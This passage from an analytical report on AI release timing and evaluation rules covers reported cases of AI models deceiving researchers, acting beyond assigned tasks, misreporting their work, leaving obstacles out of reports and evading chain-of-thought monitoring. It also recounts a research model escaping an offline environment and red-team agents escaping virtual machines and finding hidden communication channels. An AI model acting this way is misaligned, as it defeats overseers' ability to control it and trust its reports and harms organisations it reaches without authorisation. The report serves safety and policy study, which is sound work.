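OpenAI made the release more cautious by at first giving the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more defenders later. The first stage for the general version was much shorter. It went to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and was due to reach all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's launch post, quoted by Willison (2026). In a few days OpenAI could notice an obvious fault but could hardly learn from the first group's use.

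OpenAI introduced a waiting stage for internal use of its models. Each new Astra model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it as a coding agent, and they can use it more widely only after an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI does not say how long this period lasts. Anthropic, by contrast, had moved Mythos Preview straight from a small test group to widespread use.

### The September pause

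On September 20, another research model escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, after 11 days.

This time OpenAI tested the environment more aggressively before restarting. It used teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to search for ways out. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as recording measurements, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate. OpenAI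 repaired its systems using these findings and removed all live internet access from frontier training. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages.

Searching for weaknesses this way is another dangerous test, because it involves asking the most capable models to escape. The risk was lower than in July because OpenAI was watching for escapes. It reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors noticing. The company has since made such searches part of the safety cases for its training runs, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

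The 11 days were enough for a substantial repair, but possibly not a complete one. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not judge the repair beforehand.

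A broader review of past agent activity took much longer than either pause. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Most of them had presumably not known about it, which suggests that Hugging Face's quick discovery was unusual.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved instead of repaired

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch in late September. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. In internal tests, it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not as good as the company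 wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

This statement describes the faults but does not explain why OpenAI shelved the model instead of repairing it in time for October. The reason may be that this kind of fault takes longer to fix. GPT-6 Astra was dangerous mainly because of what it could do for an attacker, so OpenAI could block certain requests and restrict certain functions. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults appeared in ordinary work, and no single function was to blame. Releasing it to fewer users would still have given them an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. A monitor could have stopped some of the actions, but correcting the tendency probably required more training, which takes longer than adding a classifier. OpenAI had also paused training from September 20 to October 1.

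It was also relatively easy for OpenAI to wait, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and customers already had a very capable model. Waiting would be harder for a developer whose current model is about to fall behind a competitor's.

Reaching the Critical threshold did not by itself prevent a model's release. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the threshold, with the protections built for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI reported that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and to be honest about its limitations. Alignment evaluation results therefore seem to have made the difference between the two releases, although both models needed safeguards for their cyber abilities.

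### The successor

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17. The original launch could have fallen on any day in October, so users waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra. OpenAI has not said whether the new model is a retrained GPT-6.1 or a separate development, so these figures do not measure how long a repair took.

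Before this release, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour ahead of wider internal use, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Early tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests. This leaves it less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

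GPT-6.2 Astra still had one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave obstacles it had met out of its reports on its work. OpenAI released it while still investigating why. The omissions may be less serious than the deception in the shelved model, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two, so outsiders cannot tell how much the extra weeks helped.

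The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, saw no sign that OpenAI had a plan to fix the evasion, and thought such monitoring would soon be of little use where it matters. He also argued that a new model with alignment scores similar to the old one's amounts to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and expects more to be demanded of the models. If he is right, developers need to wait longer than it takes for a new model to match the old one's scores.

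## Rules on how long and how often to test

OpenAI decided for itself how long to hold back its Astra models. Governments have begun to write rules on the timing of tests, but none of the rules below requires a developer to test a model for a fixed number of days.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When the clock runs | Testing period | If testing is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models who have signed it | Start not specified; ends before the model goes on the market | At least 20 business days, given as an example | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
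| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nobody; developers can volunteer | Before release to trusted partners | At most 30 days | The developer may still release the model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Assessment results due by release | None | The developer may still release the model |

### The European code

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under its AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The lead drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

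Developers who sign the code promise to give their internal and external evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The code's example is at least 20 business days, which "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Because this is only an example, a developer that allows ten days has not automatically broken the code. But it must describe the evaluators' access and resources to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and the office can ask why ten days were enough.

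The wording also doesn't specify when the 20 days begin. They include time for designing the tests, so if a team spent ten days preparing and ten days with the model, the developer could argue that it had allowed 20. An evaluator who needs 20 days with a representative checkpoint would have to negotiate for that time.

The European Commission released the code on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Several external evaluations since then have been much shorter. METR delivered preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after ten days, and Britain's AISI had three working days for its sabotage tests of Claude Opus 4.6. These cases suggest that the example has not become normal practice for outside evaluators. They don't prove a breach of the code, since the developers' own teams may have had longer and an evaluator who only adapts an old test needs less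 time.

A developer can also skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already gone through the full process. It can do the same if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The code's strongest protection against unfinished testing is that the developer must complete a full risk assessment and determine that the risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market. That determination must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and safeguards that might fail. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, though the code doesn't set aside any time for the retest. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using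 its own criteria.

### Reports that can arrive after the release

The code is more exact about when documents are due. A developer must confirm its safety framework, which describes how it manages these risks, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and show it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The report on the model is due by the day of release.

The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It still has to send an interim version without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the overall risk, but the detailed test results can follow later. For a model released on June 9, 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out, the full report could have arrived as late as June 30. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and trained a new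 classifier.

These deadlines let the AI Office check a developer's reasoning but give it little chance to influence the release. If the office receives a report on launch day, it can only ask for changes to a model that people are already using.

### AEF-1

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025, describes minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which does not specify any length of time.

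The access and time an evaluator needs depend on the claim they want to make. An evaluator may need only a model's outputs to report how often it answers dangerous questions. To rule out that the model is hiding an ability, they may need access to its internal activity and a version without safeguards, and will need longer to use them. Charnock and colleagues criticise both AEF-1 and the EU code for not stating concretely when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about what is sufficient.

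AEF-1 cannot delay a release, but it may help evaluators explain why they are declining a job or withholding a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Opus 4.6.

### The American 30 days

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign a very similar draft because he worried about stifling innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive change was that the signed order cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

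The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the planned release to partners, which may come well before the public launch.

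Trump's AI order sets a 30-day maximum for the voluntary federal review of frontier models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers don't have to wait the full month and can release a model before federal testing is finished. The order also says it can't be used to create a licensing requirement.

The American order offers at most 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays. This is about the minimum that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The draft's 90 days would have contained about 64 weekdays. The order is also narrower, because the classified tests that decide which models it covers measure only cyber capabilities, while the EU code also covers biological and other weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

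Participation may be less voluntary than it looks. Lawyers at Skadden warned that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The order gave officials no veto, but ten days after Trump signed it, they used another power, an export control, to force Fable 5 offline.

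### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to write the framework. On June 26, before the framework was ready, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as it reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI expected a general release "in the coming weeks" but gave no date.

The order had described giving the government access to a model before its release to trusted partners. But with GPT-5.6, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release to those partners for a while. OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* called the partners government-approved. The difference matters because approval would give officials a say over individual customers.

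OpenAI used the preview to continue human red teaming and to find out how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. It objected to making such restrictions the long-term default because they keep the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. But it accepted this restriction as the quickest route to a wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

That process was ready by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with technology companies but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that it would exempt lower-cost "open" models. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that developers would host the models in secure environments and limit their own employees' use of them during a 30-day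 review. If this account is right, the framework goes well beyond the order, because it would also delay internal deployment.

The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. Nobody outside the process can therefore check whether the 30 days are still a maximum, or what happens if the testers need more time.

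The most recent federal dates concern oversight in general and don't determine how long a particular model is tested. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by December 31, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

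### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), both states impose duties on governance, transparency and incident reporting. Neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing, so a developer that gives an outside evaluator one week can comply if it discloses what it did.

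California can, however, fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises 20 days of testing and allows 12 has clearly violated its framework, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, a regulator would have to argue about what was appropriate. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer promises, which would make the fine less useful.

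### How often to test

A rule on duration applies to a single evaluation. Developers also need to know when to repeat the evaluation, because a model can gain abilities during training and, once finished, from better tools.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The version of October 2024 kept the fourfold threshold but extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said was to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The rewrite of February 2026 put more weight on risk reports, due every three to six months.

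In the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It dropped both figures in the February 2025 version and promised regular evaluation instead.

The two kinds of trigger can produce very different schedules. If a developer's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, it reaches a fourfold increase after about seven months and a sixfold increase after about nine. The three-month trigger in the original policies would therefore have prompted most of the tests, so DeepMind dropped the trigger that was likely to matter more.

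Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is good, since two thorough tests a year may reveal more than four hurried ones. But the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks, according to the research institute Epoch AI, which means three or four times in six months. A developer that tests only every six months could miss several important changes, so it also needs rules that trigger tests based on what has changed in the model.

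The EU code combines these approaches. Developers choose and justify trigger points for quick, often automated tests throughout a model's life. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a larger group of users, more computing power for each answer or access to new tools. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Developers must also update the report on their most capable released models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. If they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines the earlier assessment, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

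The six-month deadline will rarely matter to a company that releases models often, because each new model needs its own full assessment. It matters more for a model that stays on the market while people build better tools around it. It does not apply to a powerful model that the company never releases. SB 53 partly fills this gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

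Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Continuous monitoring against preset thresholds falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every risk treatment criterion would have scored 54%. These scores combine many criteria, so they are only a rough guide to how good the companies' testing intervals are. They also measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less often than it promises.

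The study found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. If a company publishes a log of changes and the reasons for them, readers can distinguish a sensible correction, such as a longer interval for better tests, from an unjustified weakening.

### What a fixed period protects

A fixed minimum would help evaluators most when a launch date is close. If the law guaranteed 20 business days of access, evaluators would not have to risk future access by asking for more time. Company managers would also find it harder to cut testing days to make up for delays in training.

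Competition is the other main argument for a common rule. Suppose one company is five weeks ahead of its closest rival. If only the leader waits four weeks, its lead shrinks to one week, but if both wait, it stays at five. A common rule removes much of the commercial penalty for careful testing, which a company's own policy can't do.

The American framework treats developers unequally. It exempts open models, so their developers avoid the delay. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies have read the rules, but most open-source developers were left out of the preview. A small company may be exempt today, but it cannot plan for when the rules cover its models because it has not seen them.

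### What can go wrong while the clock runs

A developer can obey a 20-day rule and still leave its evaluators with little useful time. If they lose eight days to a faulty connection to the model and another five repeating work after a new checkpoint, they have only seven days of productive testing. Under the same rule, another developer's evaluators could use all 20 days if they had a stable model and a working connection from the first morning.

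A testing period, like a wait before internal use, needs a rule on whether it restarts with each new checkpoint. The EU code takes a middle position by letting developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. A new version counts as similarly safe or safer only if it scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and has no known change that would materially raise the risk. These criteria suit a bug fix, but a clearly more capable checkpoint needs new tests, which take time whether or not the period formally restarts.

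The tester's resources also matter. The American testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An understaffed institute can do less with thirty days of access, and if it doesn't publish its findings, outsiders cannot tell how it used the time.

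Days are a poor measure of automated testing in particular. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That much computation would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s and about three days on 10,000. Under a rule that counts days, the slower search would count as ten times as much testing, although both use the same amount of computation.

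A wait of 20 business days lasts four weeks, more than half of the seven weeks that pass on average before the leading model changes. During the 90 days in the rejected draft, the leading model would have changed almost twice on average. A company that waited alone could therefore release a model that was already behind. If all companies wait, they keep their relative positions, but everyone gets each new model later, including people who would use it to repair software. The added delay may be shorter than the full waiting period, because a company can run external tests alongside its own tests and launch preparations.

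### Days or conditions

The alternative is to let a developer proceed when it has met a condition, however long that takes. For example, an evaluator might have to complete 300 independent runs on the final checkpoint without seeing a specified dangerous action. The team with seven productive days might fail this condition, even though it satisfied the 20-day rule. A developer that fixed the connection sooner could release its model sooner, so it would have a reason to help the testers.

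However, a badly chosen condition can also be too easy to meet. With enough computing power, a developer could finish 300 shallow runs in an afternoon, before anyone had found a scaffold that brings out the model's abilities. A condition on elicitation would be better, such as requiring that further improvements to the scaffold no longer raise the score much. METR's tests of the o1 models would not have met this condition, because small changes were still improving performance when the time ran out. But someone has to decide how many improvements to try, and that decision is harder to check than a date.

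The EU's requirement that risks be "acceptable" has the same difficulty. All 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The code improves on this by requiring measurable risk levels for the main dangers, but the developer still chooses the levels and decides whether it has met them.

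Some conditions may also be impossible to meet. A rule requiring a confident verdict from Apollo could have blocked Opus 4.6 indefinitely, whereas a fixed testing period would have ended.

A minimum period is most useful for preventing rushed testing, but it can pass without any useful work being done. Rule-makers can prevent this by also requiring an agreed set of tests to be finished before release, and by starting the period only when an evaluator has working access to a representative checkpoint. If the tests are unfinished when the period ends, someone other than the developer should decide whether to extend the testing. None of the American or European rules gives an outside evaluator that power.

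## Ways to leave more time for decisions and repairs

Developers can gain time without a new law if they test earlier, act on weaker evidence or prepare repairs in advance. In the hypothetical 15-day schedule, deliberation, safeguard work and a retest needed ten working days, but the developer had two. Eight designs could close part of that gap.

### Testing during training and on weaker models

Shevlane and colleagues propose testing weaker models first, then testing checkpoints of the planned model during training. If success at a dangerous task rises steadily from one model to the next, researchers can extend the trend to estimate how well the planned model will do.

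Testing early moves setup and elicitation out of the busy period before release. These two stages take seven days of the 15-day schedule. If testers complete them on an earlier checkpoint, only six days of running and analysis remain, and the remediation window grows from two days to nine. The developer is then one day short instead of eight, provided the old scaffold still suits the final model.

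Early signs have helped developers get ready. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic prepared stronger safeguards for its next top model. Signs during the training of Claude Mythos Preview also prompted its first review before internal use, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were.

Precise forecasts are much harder. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that forecasters have to track everything that changes between models, including the data, architecture and training method as well as the amount of computing power. Forecasters could earn trust with a record of accurate forecasts, but Barnett and Thiergart found no such record, and there may be too few generations of models to build one before models become dangerous.

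### Safety buffers

With a safety buffer, the developer acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. The buffer has to cover all the progress that AI could make before the next test result arrives and the next safeguard works:

**Buffer = growth per month × (months until the next test result + months until the safeguard works)**

Suppose a developer scores a dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and considers 60 dangerous. Its models improve by 3 points a month. It tests every three months, each test takes a month, and a new safeguard takes another two months. A model that narrowly passes one test could therefore improve for six months before a safeguard is in place. The developer needs a buffer of 18 points, so it must act at a score of 42.

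| Situation | Months to cover | Buffer | Score that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Tests every six months | 9 | 27 | 33 |
| Tests every three months, safeguard already built | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Tests every three months, growth twice as fast | 6 | 36 | 24 |

If the ability doubles every four months instead of rising by a fixed amount, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months. The developer therefore has to act when the model's ability is about a third of the dangerous level.

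A buffer moves the decision earlier, so that the repair can begin while models are still below the dangerous level. The test and the repair still take as long. However, the developer restricts or delays some models that would have been safe, and does so more often when capabilities grow quickly or tests are rare. Building safeguards in advance makes this less of a problem.

Developers need an even larger buffer if their tests are insensitive. In the mathematical model by Bova and colleagues, the weaker set of tests detected threshold crossings an average of 1.5 units of AI progress late, and a developer would have to add a similar delay to the buffer.

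Anthropic applied a buffer without giving it a numerical size. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because the model's evaluation results were too close to the limit. This shows that a buffer can lead a developer to act early, but not that this buffer was the right size.

### Whether early signs come early enough

Buffers depend on the assumption that warning signs appear well before the danger. The usual warning sign is a precursor capability, an easier ability that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. For example, a model might learn to find software flaws some time before it can exploit them in a well-defended system.

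Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify this assumption. A model might acquire the dangerous ability in a way that doesn't require the precursor. The two abilities might also appear together because they depend on the same underlying improvement, such as better general reasoning. Even if there is a gap, no method predicts its size, and a model could go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably do come in order, since a model is likely to manage basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden flaw, but they argue that nobody can establish this rigorously enough to rely on it for safety.

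The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5 and declared GPT-6 Astra Critical on September 1, almost seven months later, which is enough time to build substantial safeguards. But in Anthropic's test on Firefox flaws, the success rate rose from 8.8% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 88.4% with the unprotected Claude Mythos 5. A buffer of 18 percentage points would have been far too small for a developer that went directly from the first model to the second.

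Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way a test is scored. Suppose an exploit requires ten steps, and the model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 78% of the time, it completes the exploit in about 8% of attempts (0.78^10). At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A developer that measures only finished exploits sees a sudden jump. Also measuring individual steps gives earlier warning of the improvement, but requires more detailed tests. These tests don't help if the model finds a different route that skips the measured steps.

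Better elicitation, such as the step-by-step prompting that improved GPT-3's performance months after the model's release, can use up the margin without any new model. In the worked example, suppose a model scores 41 and users then find a scaffold that adds ten points. The model is now nine points below the dangerous level. That leaves room for three months of growth, but the developer needs up to six. A developer that hosts the model can restrict it, but one that has published the weights can't.

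The developer can reduce this problem by giving testers more access to the model than users will have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting evaluators fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Testers may then find out what attackers could achieve before attackers do. This approach is less convincing for a model that might act on its own, because testers would need to find the true limit of its abilities, and the model might deliberately perform badly. A safety buffer is therefore easier to justify when the risk is misuse of a hosted model than when the risk is a model acting against its developer.

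### Quick screens that trigger deep tests

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both automated tests, which can run on many models, and slower assessments by experts. A warning score on the automated tests can trigger an expert assessment.

Screening saves time mainly by reducing the number of deep tests the developer has to run. Suppose the developer produces 20 important checkpoints in a year, a screen takes half a working day, and a deep test takes 13 days, as in the hypothetical schedule. Deep tests of all 20 would take 260 working days. If the developer screens all 20 and the screens flag four, the screens and deep tests together would take 62 days. The developer can also start each deep test as soon as a screen flags the checkpoint, instead of shortly before the release.

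Astra's perfect score on an existing exploit-writing test is one example of such a warning. The score was not enough for a final classification, but it gave OpenAI a reason to delay the release while the company built a new test.

A screen that misses a dangerous model does more harm than one that raises a false alarm, because nobody then orders the deep test. Kumari relays Anthropic's November 2026 warning that single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation. For example, a user might start by asking how to help a recently widowed relative find a partner, and end up with advice for a romance scam. AI judges can also rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. The developer should therefore set the warning score low, accept some false alarms and also run the deep test on a random sample of unflagged checkpoints.

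Screening tests also stop saving time once every new model triggers them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed most or all of the relevant automated tests, so their developers needed harder tests that they didn't have.

### Simulating a release from past conversations

OpenAI has developed a different kind of automated test, which forecasts how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

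1. Take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use AI graders to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and treat the rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, use the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

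The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The combined accuracy figures cover forecasts for the last three models.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts.

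The simulation made a much larger error on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering may fix. They also applied the automated search to GPT-5.1 in retrospect and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release.

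#### The registered predictions for GPT-5.4

The researchers publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, which they describe as before the release, so that they could not adjust the forecasts to fit the results. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which were made without knowledge of the outcomes but too late to influence the release.

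The researchers compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was no better than this baseline overall, though it did better in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It seemed to beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected mistakes after seeing the outcomes and don't treat this as confirmation. The original March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

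The method looks promising for noticing large changes, but this evidence is too weak to justify skipping other tests. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. A developer also can't know beforehand which rates will change.

#### What the simulation saves and misses

Once a developer has built the system, it can reuse the conversations and graders for every model, so running and analysing the tests depends more on computing power than on staff time. The simulation is also hard for models to recognise as a test. GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

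The method can also help before internal deployment. OpenAI used about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. Another AI model imitated the tools' responses, so the new model couldn't damage real systems. A third model, asked to tell a real session from a simulated one, was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluations that never touch live systems are particularly valuable after the attack on Hugging Face.

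OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers also can't learn from old conversations how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. The simulation measures what a model does for ordinary users, so developers still need dangerous-capability evaluations to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it.

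Outside evaluators can use a less accurate version of this method that relies on public data. Its average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

### Decisions made before the results arrive

A developer can write down in advance what it will do after each possible result, who will decide and how quickly. For example, if tests confirm a dangerous ability, the developer could automatically limit the release to vetted users until a retest, and a named executive could have one day to approve any exception. The plan also needs to cover the possibility that an evaluator reaches no verdict, as happened with Apollo Research and Opus 4.6.

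The plan shortens deliberation. In the 15-day schedule, deciding instantly would save at most two days, so the repair would finish at least six days late instead of eight. The plan saves more time if it also requires engineers to prepare a safeguard during the tests.

After an alert at OpenAI on June 27, staff on call let the run continue, which shows why the plan has to name a decision-maker. OpenAI later required staff to pause a run when in doubt, so they no longer need to find the right person first. The change seems sensible, but OpenAI has published no comparison of decisions before and after it.

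A plan fails if the company can easily reinterpret it, as OpenAI did when it read its rule on internal use more narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex. Publishing the plan and recording every exception would make such changes easier to notice.

Promised release dates also put pressure on decision-makers. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to keep the option of switching to a smaller or less risky version of the model, and to have other useful projects ready to use the computers when a training run stops. A pause is then less disruptive, so managers have less reason to dismiss a warning. OpenAI postponed Astra without breaking a promise because it had not announced a date. Withholding a date is harder when a large customer or investor wants one, though the company can promise access to its best approved model instead of a specific new model.

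### Staged release

Releasing a model to a few users first lets developers do some of the testing and repair while the model can harm fewer people, though the tests take just as long.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 sessions. If 1,000 people each use it for 20 sessions a day in the first stage of release, they complete 200,000 sessions in ten days, and there is an 86% chance that the problem occurs at least once. With ten million people using it at the same rate, it would occur about 2,000 times a day. A good monitoring system therefore has a reasonable chance of finding the problem in the first stage, before it occurs thousands of times.

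The limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave OpenAI time for further tests, and the limited release of Mythos Preview gave software maintainers time for repairs. With Astra, however, OpenAI planned to expand access from selected organisations to all paying users within days. When OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4, it measured real behaviour from the 7th to the 21st day after release, so a first stage of a few days would end before a similar check was complete.

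Developers could combine the two methods by registering forecasts before the first stage and, at the planned end of each stage, widening access only if the measured rates are still close to those forecast.

The first users may also be less likely than later users to misuse the model. Vetted organisations rarely try to get help with a biological weapon, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe. Developers still need testers who deliberately attack the safeguards. Staged release cannot replace missing tests when a single misuse could kill thousands of people.

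### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. If they already have working access, setup takes much less time, and testing can start months before the release.

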